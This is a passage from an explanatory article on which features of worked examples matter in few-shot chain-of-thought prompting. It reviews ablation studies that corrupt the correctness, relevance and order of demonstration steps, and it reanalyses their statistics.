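# Which features of worked examples matter in few-shot chain-of-thought prompting: correctness, relevance, order and length of steps

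## Worked examples in prompts and how their features are tested

In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the user gives a large language model several solved problems, each with its reasoning written out, followed by a new problem. The model continues the text in the same manner, writing its own reasoning and then an answer. Its weights do not change, so the examples affect the answer only as part of the text the model reads. Researchers can therefore easily test the examples' features by editing the prompt. They can make the steps wrong, replace them with steps about another problem, shuffle them, or make them longer or shorter, and then count how many new problems the model still solves.

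### The parts of a worked example

Much of this research uses the same set of example problems. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. How many remain? A *demonstration* is one such problem with its solution. Under *standard prompting*, the solution is only the answer, 39. Chain-of-thought prompting adds a *rationale* between the question and the answer: the sisters start with 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates and eat 35, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. Each sentence or equation of the rationale is a *step*, although papers count steps differently.

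Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight demonstrations by hand, including Leah's, and used the same eight on every math benchmark with free-form answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 15.6% of grade-school word problems with standard prompting and 46.9% with rationales, while Google's PaLM 540B solved 17.9% and 56.9%. Small models of the time gained nothing. The 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, mostly because small models wrote fluent rationales that made no sense.

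A model can also write out its reasoning without demonstrations, which is called *zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting*. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gave the model its own reasoning back and asked for the answer. On the same word problems, text-davinci-002 scored 10.4% when asked for the answer directly, 15.6% with eight standard demonstrations, 40.7% with the one-line instruction and 48.7% with eight demonstrations that included rationales. The instruction alone therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement over standard demonstrations that the demonstrations with rationales did, and scored eight points lower than they did.

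That eight-point gain from demonstrations has since shrunk. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models such as the Qwen2.5 series and found that demonstrations mostly did no better than the instruction alone, though they still helped older models such as LLaMA2-7B. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared answers with and without reasoning across many datasets and found a similar gain from reasoning whether or not the prompt included demonstrations.

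### The benchmarks

Most results in this literature come from GSM8K, which was released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and 1,319 of them are for testing. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems at five difficulty levels. Models in 2021 solved 3.0% to 6.9% of them. SVAMP and ASDiv contain shorter word problems. MAWPS has four parts, SingleOp, SingleEq, AddSub and MultiArith, and only MultiArith regularly needs several steps.

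None of these benchmarks is hard any more. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) reports that frontier models score about 95% on GSM8K and above 90% on MATH. It traces many of the remaining errors to faulty questions, estimated at 5% of GSM8K. GSM8K's creators had estimated under 2%. A cleaned test set, GSM8K-Platinum, keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 problems, and researchers still report results on both versions (for example, *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting*, 2026). These high scores are a problem for experiments on demonstrations. If a model solves 95% of the questions without demonstrations, adding one can't raise its score by much, and spoiling the demonstration will probably look harmless whatever the model does with it.

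Scoring can also distort comparisons between zero-shot and few-shot prompting. Common scripts for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the answer. If the instruction tells the model to put its answer in a box, and no demonstration shows it where to stop, the last number may not be the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that this made zero-shot prompting look worse than few-shot, so part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations was that the script could extract the answer. When they scored the number in the box instead, zero-shot did better.

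### The first ablations

An *ablation* removes or corrupts one feature, keeps the rest as fixed as possible, and measures the effect. Wei and colleagues ran three, each testing a mundane explanation of why rationales help.

The rationale may help only because it makes the model write down the equation. This was tested with demonstrations cut down to the equation and the answer, which for the Leah problem would be something like 32 + 42 − 35 = 39.

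Perhaps the model benefits only from doing more computation, regardless of which words it writes. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a longer output means more computation before the answer. To test this, the second ablation replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation.

The third possibility was that a rationale in the prompt merely activates relevant knowledge from training. If so, it should help whether it comes before or after the answer. To test this, the researchers put the reasoning after the answer in the examples, so that the model would also answer first and explain afterwards.

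The fullest results are for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, in percent correct:

| Prompt (Wei and colleagues, LaMDA 137B) | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompting | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Intact rationales | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots only | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

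Examples that replace the reasoning with dots, or place it after the answer, score within two points of standard prompting on every benchmark. Examples that give only equations do better on some benchmarks. They score within a point of full rationales on the short problems in ASDiv, but don't improve on standard prompting on GSM8K.

The paper's explanation is that GSM8K questions are too complicated to turn into an equation in one step. Its example is a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. With equation-only prompting, LaMDA confused minutes with points and wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. With full rationales, it worked out 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second period and then 9 in total. The equation-only answer also had an arithmetic error. 4 + 20 × 0.25 happens to equal 9, so correct arithmetic would have hidden the mistake in the equation.

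Moving the reasoning after the answer is the cleanest of the three ablations, because the prompt keeps nearly all of its content and only the position changes. The benefit vanished, so reading rationales was not enough, and the model had to write its own before answering. The effect was starker outside arithmetic, where LaMDA's accuracy fell from 77.5% to zero on joining the last letters of two names, and from 99.6% to 50.2%, which is chance, on tracking a flipped coin.

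The dots are weaker evidence. An equation is much shorter than the rationale around it, so the dotted prompts allowed only part of the extra computation that a full rationale allows. LaMDA also hadn't been trained to use dots for anything. The result still counts against the idea that a few extra tokens of any kind are enough.

LaMDA also performed poorly on GSM8K. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by only 7.8 points, so the ablations had little gain to remove. Wei and colleagues repeated them on PaLM 540B, where the gain was five times as large, and described the same pattern. Models from 2025 respond differently, at least when the prompt also contains an instruction to reason step by step. In most of their settings, Cheng and colleagues found no significant loss in performance after blanking out half the tokens in the demonstrations.

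### Splitting the rationale into numbers and wording

These three ablations treat the rationale as a block that is present, missing or misplaced, and don't test what it has to contain. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) took up that question late that year in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a study that much later work builds on. They wanted to know whether wrong reasoning in the demonstrations would do as little damage as random labels had, surprisingly, done in earlier work on classification tasks.

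They divide a rationale into two components. *Bridging objects* are the things the model has to pass through to reach the answer. In arithmetic, these are the numbers and equations, such as 32, 42 and 32 + 42 = 74. *Language templates* are the wording around them, such as "So in total they had". Each component can have or lack two properties.

- *Relevance* means that the component comes from the question. Bridging objects are relevant if they start from the exact numbers in the question. Templates are relevant if they speak of the same people and things and work towards what the question asks.
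- *Coherence* means correct order. A later step may rest on an earlier one, never the reverse, so a rationale that uses 74 before it has introduced 32 and 42 is incoherent.

A third property, *validity*, is whether the steps follow logically from one another and lead to the answer. A rationale can be relevant and coherent but still invalid.

Two components and two properties give four ablations. Spoiling a property in both components at once gives two more, and invalid reasoning makes seven. Applied to Leah's problem, they come out like this:

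| Setting in Wang and colleagues | What the demonstration now contains | Answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid reasoning | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 | 39 |
| Numbers out of order | Leah begins with 32 + 42 = 74, her sister with 32 | 39 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 21 |
| Wording out of order | The eating comes first, the starting amounts after it | 39 |
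| Irrelevant wording | Patricia measures her hair, in inches, using 32, 42 and 35 | 39 |
| Numbers and wording out of order | Both kinds of shuffling together | 39 |
| Irrelevant numbers and wording | Patricia's hair again, now with 19, 31 and 29 | 21 |

To make the invalid rationales, the researchers kept the opening steps, which only restate facts from the question, and rewrote the rest by hand. They wanted the reasoning to be drastically wrong rather than contain a single error. For example, the 6 in Leah's last step has no source in the problem or the earlier steps. To make rationales incoherent, they shuffled parts of them. For irrelevant numbers, they substituted random ones and redid the arithmetic so the calculations stayed correct. For irrelevant wording, they used the text of a random GSM8K solution. All six relevance and coherence settings start from intact rationales, which separates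 their effects from the effect of invalid logic.

As the last column shows, the two settings with irrelevant numbers also change the answer, so the demonstration gives 21 as the answer to 32 plus 42 minus 35. In these settings, neither the steps nor the answer matches the question. The other five settings, including the one with invalid reasoning, keep the correct answer.

The rest of the set-up is the same throughout. The prompt contains the eight demonstrations from Wei and colleagues, lightly edited to put the restated facts first and to explain brief steps more fully. These edits changed accuracy from 48.1% to 48.5%. The main model is text-davinci-002, with text-davinci-003, PaLM and Flan-PaLM as checks. To save money, testing uses 800 questions drawn at random from GSM8K's 1,319. Decoding is greedy, meaning the model always writes the most probable next token, so in principle a prompt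 yields the same output every time. A second task, Bamboogle, has 125 factual questions that require combining two or more facts, such as who someone's grandchild was.

Wang and colleagues scored the reasoning as well as the final answers. They measured what share of the intermediate numbers a solution must derive, such as the 74 in Leah's case, appeared in the model's output. With intact demonstrations, the share was 43.9%. This measure gives credit to a rationale that goes wrong only in the last line, which answer accuracy counts as a total failure. It ignores wording, but in a hand check of 20 outputs per setting, every correct number came with correct wording.

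### How much of the gain survives

On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% with standard prompting, 48.5% with intact rationales and 39.5% with invalid ones. The paper's main finding is that prompts with invalid reasoning keep over 80 to 90% of the performance achieved with intact rationales, depending on the metric. For answer accuracy, the share is 81% (39.5 / 48.5).

That ratio flatters the ablation. Standard prompting, with no rationales at all, "keeps" 15.4 / 48.5, or 32%, by the same reckoning. A better measure asks how much of the improvement is left:

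share of the gain retained = (ablated accuracy − standard accuracy) / (intact accuracy − standard accuracy)

The measure is the share of the rationales' benefit that remains after they are damaged. It is 0 if the damaged rationales do no better than none, 1 if they do as well as the intact ones, and negative if they do worse than none. For invalid reasoning it is (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1, or 73%. Because most of the benefit remains, this weakens the conclusion but does not reverse it.

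The share of the gain retained also puts the older ablations on the same scale. With equation-only prompting, LaMDA retained 89% of its gain on ASDiv, 78% on SVAMP, 47% on MAWPS and −14% on GSM8K. But the share is unstable when the gain is small. On GSM8K, a one-point change in accuracy changes LaMDA's share by 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for text-davinci-002. For a current model near maximum accuracy, the gain can be close to zero, which makes the share meaningless.

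The choice of baseline is also somewhat questionable, because standard demonstrations both omit reasoning and show the model a format in which the answer comes immediately. Part of the 33-point gain therefore comes from simply letting the model write out its reasoning, which Kojima and colleagues achieved by adding one sentence to the prompt. Their zero-shot score of 40.7% for the same model is slightly above the 39.5% for invalid demonstrations. The two figures come from different question samples and different ways of extracting the answer, so a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the "73% of the gain" may have been achievable without demonstrations.

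### Sampling error and other noise

A score on 800 questions is an estimate of what the model would score on all questions of that kind. If the true accuracy is p and there are n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 48.5% on 800 questions, that is √(0.485 × 0.515 / 800), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points on the full GSM8K test set and around 4.5 on Bamboogle's 125 questions, so a difference of a few points on Bamboogle is weak evidence of a real difference.

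Comparing two prompts on the same questions is more precise than treating their scores as independent, because the questions that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Wang and colleagues report that on 196 of the 800 questions, only one of the two prompts gave the right answer. It was the prompt with intact demonstrations on 134 of those and the prompt with invalid ones on 62. The difference is 72 questions, or 9.0 points, with a paired standard error of about 1.7. Invalid reasoning therefore lowered accuracy by between 5.6 and 12.4 points. If the 33.1-point gain is treated as exact, the invalid demonstrations kept between about 63% and 83% of it.

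None of that covers the choice of demonstrations. Each setting used one set of eight rationales, and another author's invalid rationales might have scored higher or lower. Wei and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. When three of them separately wrote rationales for the same eight problems, LaMDA's GSM8K scores were 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%. The spread was 3.3 points, compared with a total gain of 7.8 from chain-of-thought prompting. The ± figures in their tables are smaller and measure variation from reordering the same demonstrations. If an ablation uses one hand-written prompt per setting and moves accuracy by two or three points, its effect is hard to distinguish from that of a change of author.

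### What a spoiled prompt can reveal

An ablation tests which features of the prompt affect the model's accuracy. If accuracy collapses when the steps are about Patricia's hair, the model was using something that the change removed. If accuracy holds, the model didn't need the altered feature for those questions, given the rest of the prompt. Demonstrations are redundant, so the rest of the prompt can make up for a spoiled feature. The invalid version of Leah's problem, for example, still has her question, her numbers, the layout of a solution and the correct answer. When either of two features is enough to maintain accuracy, spoiling one at a time will make both look unimportant.

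It is harder to establish why wrong steps leave a model's accuracy unchanged. The model may not use the steps at all, it may copy their layout but not their logic, or it may correct them because its training included so many correct solutions. All three explanations predict about the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues favour the view that the ability to reason comes from pretraining and that demonstrations mainly set the form of the output. They point to Flan-PaLM, which was trained on worked arithmetic and whose accuracy on GSM8K did not fall in any of the seven settings. That result fits their account, but it would equally fit a model that did not use the demonstrations.

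Two prompts can also give equal accuracy while the model fails on different questions. Cheng and colleagues found that LLaMA3.1-8B was almost exactly as accurate on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none. It got 91 questions wrong in both conditions, another 92 only without demonstrations, and another 91 only with them.

Changing only one feature of the demonstrations at a time is also difficult, even in newer work. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) tested whether demonstrations without reasoning made models less likely to use formulas they had already learned. As a control, it used ten demonstrations with full derivations for a neighbouring task in the same science. In one of five comparisons, accuracy was 88.3% with no demonstrations, 72.7% with bare inputs and outputs, 77.5% with derivations for the neighbouring tasks and 99.7% with derivations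 for the task itself. Adding reasoning seems to have recovered only a little of the lost accuracy, but the control changed the task and the formula as well as the format. The paper concedes that prompts of this kind cannot fully separate the causes, and leaves that to measurements inside the model.

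## Whether the demonstrated steps must be correct

A worked solution can contain false arithmetic, such as 5 + 4 = 7, or correct arithmetic that is irrelevant to the question. It can also use a number not given in the question, or end in the wrong answer. Any of these faults makes the solution invalid, because valid steps must follow from the question or from earlier steps, and together must establish the answer. Experiments on "incorrect reasoning" differ in which faults they introduce, and this explains a good part of their apparent disagreement.

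The steps in a worked example can be relevant and coherent without being valid. For example, a solution can use the question's numbers and combine them in a sensible order without justifying its answer.

### An invalid solution, line by line

Wang and colleagues wrote solutions of this kind for all eight of their demonstrations. For Leah's chocolates, where the correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39, the invalid version runs as follows:

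| Step | Is the sum true? | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42 | No sum | Nothing; it restates the question |
| The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah | Yes | It follows from the question but doesn't help to answer it |
| After they ate 35, 10 + 35 = 45 | Yes | It adds the sister's lead to the chocolates eaten, which is a count of nothing |
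| They had 45 − 6 = 39 left | Yes | The 6 has no source |

The solution has faulty logic, but it is still relevant, since it is about the sisters' chocolates and uses 32, 42 and 35. It is also coherent, since the 10 and the 45 each appear before a later step uses them.

The other seven solutions work in much the same way. In one problem, a grove has 15 trees and then 21 after workers plant some more, so the workers planted six. The invalid solution adds 15 and 21 to get 36, then divides by six workers, although the question never gives the number of workers. The arithmetic in all eight solutions is correct, but at least five use a number that the question doesn't supply to reach the right answer. Seven of the eight reach the right answer. The exception is a problem about lost golf balls, where the invalid solution ends in 37 and the correct answer is 33.

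The ablation therefore mainly tests whether the demonstrations must use the right operations. They still contain correct arithmetic, the numbers from the question and, almost always, the right answer.

### What the invalid steps cost

The invalid steps lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.5% to 39.5%, but the quality of its intermediate steps fell less. Wang and colleagues scored those steps by F1, which combines recall (the share of the necessary numbers that the model wrote down) with precision (the share of the numbers it wrote down that were necessary). F1 fell from 48.3 to 43.9, so the model kept 91% of its score. That percentage is hard to interpret because standard prompting produces no steps to score, so there is no baseline for judging how much of the 48.3 came from the demonstrations.

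The model did not imitate the bad logic. When it reached the right answer, it nearly always used valid steps, and the loss of accuracy was about the same on short and long problems. The researchers also read 20 solutions that went wrong only with the invalid demonstrations and 20 that went wrong only with the intact ones. Misunderstanding the question was the most common error in both groups (9 and 11 solutions), followed by a missing step (7 and 5) and miscalculation (4 in each).

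They concluded from this that there was a "low chance for any systematic difference" between the two prompts. The error counts don't support that conclusion. With 20 solutions in each group, even a gap of 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. More importantly, two prompts can lead to the same kinds of mistakes even if one leads to more of them.

Their other evidence was that the prompts disagreed on 196 of the 800 questions, and the invalid prompt was right on 62 of these. They took this as a sign that the validity of the demonstrations was not strongly connected to output quality. But two equally good prompts would also disagree on many questions, so the relevant measure is how the disagreements split. If validity made no difference, each of the 196 would be like a coin flip, and each prompt should win about 98, with a standard deviation of √196 / 2 = 7. The intact prompt won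 134, 36 more than expected, or just over five standard deviations.

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes, puts the same comparison into one number:

(134 − 62)² / (134 + 62) = 5,184 / 196 ≈ 26.4

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the two prompts were equally good, a value of 26.4 or more would occur about three times in ten million. So there is a systematic but modest difference, at least between these two prompts.

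Bamboogle's factual questions give weaker evidence in the same direction. To identify a king's grandchild, one invalid demonstration names his kingdom, then the kingdom's founder, then the founder's child, and the final name happens to be correct. Two of the four demonstrations end in a wrong answer, and one of these gives intoxication as the cause of death of a fashion designer who was shot. With the invalid demonstrations, the answer score fell from 45.2 to 39.4. Standard prompting scored 20.6, so the model retained 76% of the gain. The valid and invalid prompts scored differently on 20 questions, and the valid one scored higher on 14 of them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

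### Stronger models lose less

Wang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison on three other models. In percent correct:

| Model | Standard prompting | Intact steps | Invalid steps | Share of the gain retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 73% |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 92% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% |

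Text-davinci-003's three-point loss with the invalid demonstrations is within sampling error, and its intermediate steps scored slightly better with them than with the intact ones. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked arithmetic, showed no loss.

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) reused the same eight invalid solutions a few months later. The paper tested whether a model would stick to a correct answer when a user argued for a wrong one. The model first solved each problem with demonstrations in its prompt, then debated the answer without them. If the demonstrations had taught the model how to reason, it would enter the debate without an ability it had just used. To check for this, Wang, Yue and Sun swapped in the invalid demonstrations and measured accuracy on 600 GSM8K questions. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) scored 77.3% with valid steps and 79.2% with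 invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 89.8% with valid steps and 89.5% with invalid ones.

The standard error of the difference between each model's two scores is about 2.4 points for ChatGPT and 1.8 for GPT-4. These figures treat the two scores as independent, which overstates the uncertainty. A nine-point loss like that of text-davinci-002 would have shown up clearly in either model, but a loss of two or three points might not have.

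The researchers also tested ChatGPT on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. They had ChatGPT write the invalid solutions by giving it the wrong answer and asking it to argue for that answer. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 74.3% on 400 puzzles, a drop smaller than its standard error of 3.0 points.

These results don't show that ChatGPT and GPT-4 learned something from the demonstrations despite the bad logic, because the check has no condition without demonstrations and so can't show whether they improved performance at all. Wang, Yue and Sun note that ChatGPT often reasoned step by step without being asked, and they added demonstrations mainly because its answers were otherwise long and messy. An invalid solution with a tidy layout can keep answers short and tidy as well as a valid one can. Cheng and colleagues' finding that models from 2025 tolerated blanked-out demonstrations is consistent with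 this explanation.

### Invalid steps on harder tasks

One objection to the original ablation was that it covered only a couple of fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which the best models of 2022, answering directly, did worse than the average human rater. The tasks range from evaluating logical expressions to working out dates. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's model for code, with three demonstrations per task. They rewrote each demonstration once, making the steps nonsensical but keeping the correct answer, and did not tune them afterwards.

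Their date example supposes that tomorrow is 11/12/2019, infers that today is 11/12/2018, and concludes that the date one year ago was 11/11/2018. The conclusion is right because the second error undoes the first. The logical example also contains two errors that cancel out. The expression to evaluate is "not (not not True)", which is False. The solution drops one "not" on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives, then drops another for the same reason. Each dropped "not" reverses the result, so dropping two leaves it unchanged.

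Averaged over all 23 tasks, accuracy was highest with the intact demonstrations, slightly lower with the invalid ones, and lower still with demonstrations that gave only answers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that "completely illogical reasoning" does no significant harm, but they judged this from charts of accuracy, without a statistical test of the remaining gap.

The average also makes the invalid prompts look somewhat better than they are. Codex gained from rationales mostly on the algorithmic tasks, and on the language tasks rationales helped little or even hurt. Where valid rationales don't help, making them invalid can't remove a benefit, so including such tasks pulls the average gap between valid and invalid prompts towards zero. Results varied a great deal between tasks, and neither kind of prompt did better on all of them. Still, the study extends the finding well beyond word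 problems, with demonstrations that a different group wrote.

While preparing the prompts, the researchers found that some of the published "valid" demonstrations for these tasks already contained errors. One arithmetic solution replaces −41 with −61, then gives −61 × −3 as 123. The correct product is 183, and 123 is what the original −41 would give. A navigation problem puts a walker at (0, 7) instead of (0, 0). The third error is a misspelled name. The creators of the prompts confirmed all three. Flaws in three tasks out of 23 don't tell us much about how models respond to bad logic, but they do show that the "intact" condition in such experiments can contain errors.

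### False sums

The invalid solutions for Leah and the others contain no false arithmetic. Two studies from 2022 did introduce it, with very different results.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) kept the wording of the demonstrations but made the equations false. In one demonstration, Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mother and father. The text correctly states that this makes four more, but the equation that follows is 5 + 4 = 7. On GSM8K, Codex scored 65.6% with true equations and 65.5% with false ones. PaLM 540B rose from 60.8% to 63.5%, and text-davinci-002 from 46.9% to 52.4%. The text-davinci-002 result is not good evidence that false equations help, because that model's score varied with a standard deviation of 6.2 points when the intact demonstrations were merely reordered.

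PaLM 62B was the only model that lost more than a fraction of a point, scoring 27.4% with true equations and 24.4% with false ones. The paper counts this as no difference because McNemar's test gave p = 0.04 and the researchers had set their threshold at 0.01. It would count as a loss at the more common threshold of 0.05. The researchers ran each prompt three times with different random seeds, and all three runs with true equations beat all three with false ones. The loss is probably real but small, and the model retained 83% of its gain.

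Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, also falsified the sums but let the error run through to the end. In their version of Leah's problem, 32 + 42 = 62, then 62 − 35 = 27, and the answer is 27. This did far more damage:

| Model (GSM8K, percent correct) | Standard prompting | Correct steps | False sums and answers | Share of the gain retained |
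| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 175B | 5.5 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 48% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 7.5 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 51% |
| text-davinci-001 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | −7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 26.5 | 57.5 | 16.5 | −32% |

The model that did best with correct steps lost the most. Text-davinci-002 also did worse with false sums than with missing ones. When Ye and colleagues left a blank where 74 should have been, it scored 29.5%, close to its score with standard prompting. When they put 62 there and ended with the wrong answer, it scored ten points below standard prompting.

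These results are hard to reconcile with those of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh. Both studies tested text-davinci-002 on GSM8K using demonstrations adapted from Wei and colleagues, with false sums put in, yet the model scored 52.4% in one and 16.5% in the other. Standard prompting gave 16.1% in one and 26.5% in the other, so differences in set-up unrelated to the errors may account for about ten points, but most of the 35.9-point gap remains unexplained.

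The wrong final answers are a plausible cause, since Wang and colleagues kept seven of eight answers correct and their invalid steps lowered accuracy by only nine points. But wrong answers alone are not enough to make a prompt fail. Ye and colleagues also tested joining the last letters of two words, with demonstrations in which "Bill" ends in y, "Gates" ends in e and the answer is "ye". With these, text-davinci-002 scored 99.5%, against 100% with correct demonstrations and 16.0% with standard prompting. It evidently followed the demonstrated procedure without copying the false letters.

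Perhaps the difference is that a sum like 32 + 42 = 62 looks like ordinary careless arithmetic, which is common in training data and easy for a model to continue, whereas people rarely write that "Bill" ends in y. Testing this guess would require varying the size of the errors and the correctness of the final answers separately, on the same questions. It would also help to test a procedure that models have learned less well than decimal arithmetic, such as addition in base 9, because a model could then rely less on its training when the demonstrated steps are wrong.

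### False facts

The clearest case of incorrect steps ruining a prompt comes from outside mathematics. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had a model judge whether sentences about sport are plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." In the correct rationale, Murray is a basketball player and being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the answer is yes. In the false version, he is a soccer player and being perfect from the line is part of soccer. The yes-or-no answers stay correct, but fifteen of the sixteen factual statements in the eight demonstrations are false.

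Codex fell from 98.3% to 53.5%, PaLM 540B from 95.4% to 53.7% and text-davinci-002 from 82.1% to 66.2%. All three did worse than with standard prompting, and two of them did little better than guessing. The same paper also falsified dates in a calendar task, and this did about as little harm as the false sums.

The false facts carried over into the models' reasoning, unlike the invalid arithmetic. In most of the outputs the researchers inspected, PaLM 62B placed the athlete or the activity in the wrong sport, for instance by calling the hockey player Mathew Barzal a basketball player. The sentences had the right form, and the conclusion often followed from them.

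Another of their experiments helps to explain why. Each question names an athlete and an activity, and the model has to supply the sport. When the researchers replaced the activity in the rationales with a placeholder, PaLM 62B still scored 92.1%. It scored 85.9% with a placeholder for the athlete, and only 64.6% with a placeholder for the sport, which is below standard prompting. The sport is the only information the rationale adds, and the answer depends on it. If the demonstrations consistently show the wrong sport, a model that follows them will get that step wrong.

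In the false-sum version of Shawn's toys, by contrast, most of the rationale is still right. The quantities, the step that two gifts of two make four, and the choice to add are all correct. A model can follow these steps and do the last addition correctly. The harm from errors thus seems to depend on how much useful content they replace and on whether the model can easily supply the right content itself.

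### When the values change

Mishra and Thakkar (2023), in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Language Models*, seem to contradict Wang and colleagues. They expected to find that a model uses only the structure of a rationale, but they rejected this hypothesis and concluded that correct demonstrations are essential.

They tested text-davinci-002 on 900 math word problems from GSM8K, SVAMP, ASDiv and the four parts of MAWPS, plus 250 other questions about dates, coin flips and manipulating words and lists. In one condition they changed every value in the rationales, and in another they changed the operators, so that a plus might become a minus. They left the final answers correct throughout. Changing the values reduced accuracy most, including on MAWPS, SVAMP and ASDiv. On MAWPS, accuracy fell below that of standard prompting, but on GSM8K the prompts with changed values still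 beat standard prompting. Wrong operators and misordered sentences did less harm.

The scores behind this finding are fairly noisy. The 900 questions were spread over seven sets, or about 130 per set, which gives each score a standard error of around four points. The model also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so its output would vary between runs. An answer was marked wrong if it departed from the format in the demonstrations, even when the number was right.

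Differences in how the two studies changed the rationale explain most of the conflict with the earlier study. Mishra and Thakkar changed the values in the solution but not in the question. Leah would still have 32 chocolates in the question, but the first step of the solution would use another number. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this makes the numbers irrelevant as well as the steps invalid. Wang and colleagues' own ablation with irrelevant numbers lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K to 27.5%, compared with 39.5% for invalid logic and 15.4% for standard prompting. Mishra and Thakkar found the same order on that benchmark. Their operator condition is closer to the invalid-logic ablation, since it makes the reasoning wrong but keeps the question's numbers, and it was one of the milder changes.

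A simpler explanation for the drop below standard prompting on MAWPS is that most of its problems need only one or two steps, so rationales help less to begin with and even a moderate loss can cancel the gain. Mishra and Thakkar noticed that, after the changes, accuracy held up better on GSM8K and MultiArith, which need the most steps and where intact rationales had helped most.

Some of the model's replies also suggest how changed values hurt performance. In one problem, Isabel uploads two pictures from her phone and four from her camera and sorts them into three equal albums. The model wrote that she had 18 pictures, that 2 + 4 = 8 and that 18 / 8 is 2, and then gave the correct answer, 2. It had copied the pattern of writing numbers that don't fit, and apparently found the answer without using them. That can work on a problem this easy, but on a longer one, a model that fills its rationale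 with useless numbers loses the intermediate results it needs.

However, the value condition doesn't isolate relevance. Changing every number in a solution while keeping the answer also breaks the link between the last step and the answer, and it may make the sums false. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh made a cleaner comparison by changing the values in the question and the solution together. Shawn now starts with 5.5 toys and gets 2.5 from each parent, and the solution correctly arrives at 10.5. With such demonstrations, PaLM 62B scored 28.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.4% for the originals. Wang and colleagues object that these prompts don't test incorrect reasoning, because the altered solutions are still correct for the altered questions. That makes them useful here, since they test a change of values separately from a loss of correctness, and in this test the change of values did not lower accuracy.

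## Whether the steps must concern the question asked

Changing the numbers in both a demonstration's question and its solution did not lower accuracy, but changing them only in the solution did. So a rationale may need to fit the question above it, whatever the numbers are. Wang and colleagues tested this fit, or relevance, separately for a rationale's numbers and its wording.

Numbers in a rationale are relevant if they are given in the question, and wording is relevant if it keeps to the question's people, things and goal. If a question asks for Dambar Shah's grandchild, a rationale that looks for his brother-in-law has irrelevant wording, even if it names the right people.

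"Relevance" has two other uses in this literature. It can describe a single step, as when a rationale fits its question but also contains an off-topic remark about the price of chocolate. Adding such a step tests distraction, because all the useful steps are still there. Other papers use "relevance" for the similarity between a demonstration's question and the test question. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), for example, notes that a solution can be correct for its own question but irrelevant to a new one. Wei and colleagues' eight demonstrations are irrelevant to most of GSM8K in this sense, yet they raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 33 points. In the ablations, relevance is a relation between the parts of a single demonstration, regardless of the test question.

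### Leah's chocolates and Patricia's hair

The question about Leah stays the same in all four versions below.

| Version | Rationale | Answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister 42, so 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 |
| Irrelevant numbers | Leah had 19 chocolates and her sister 31, so 19 + 31 = 50. They ate 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 | 21 |
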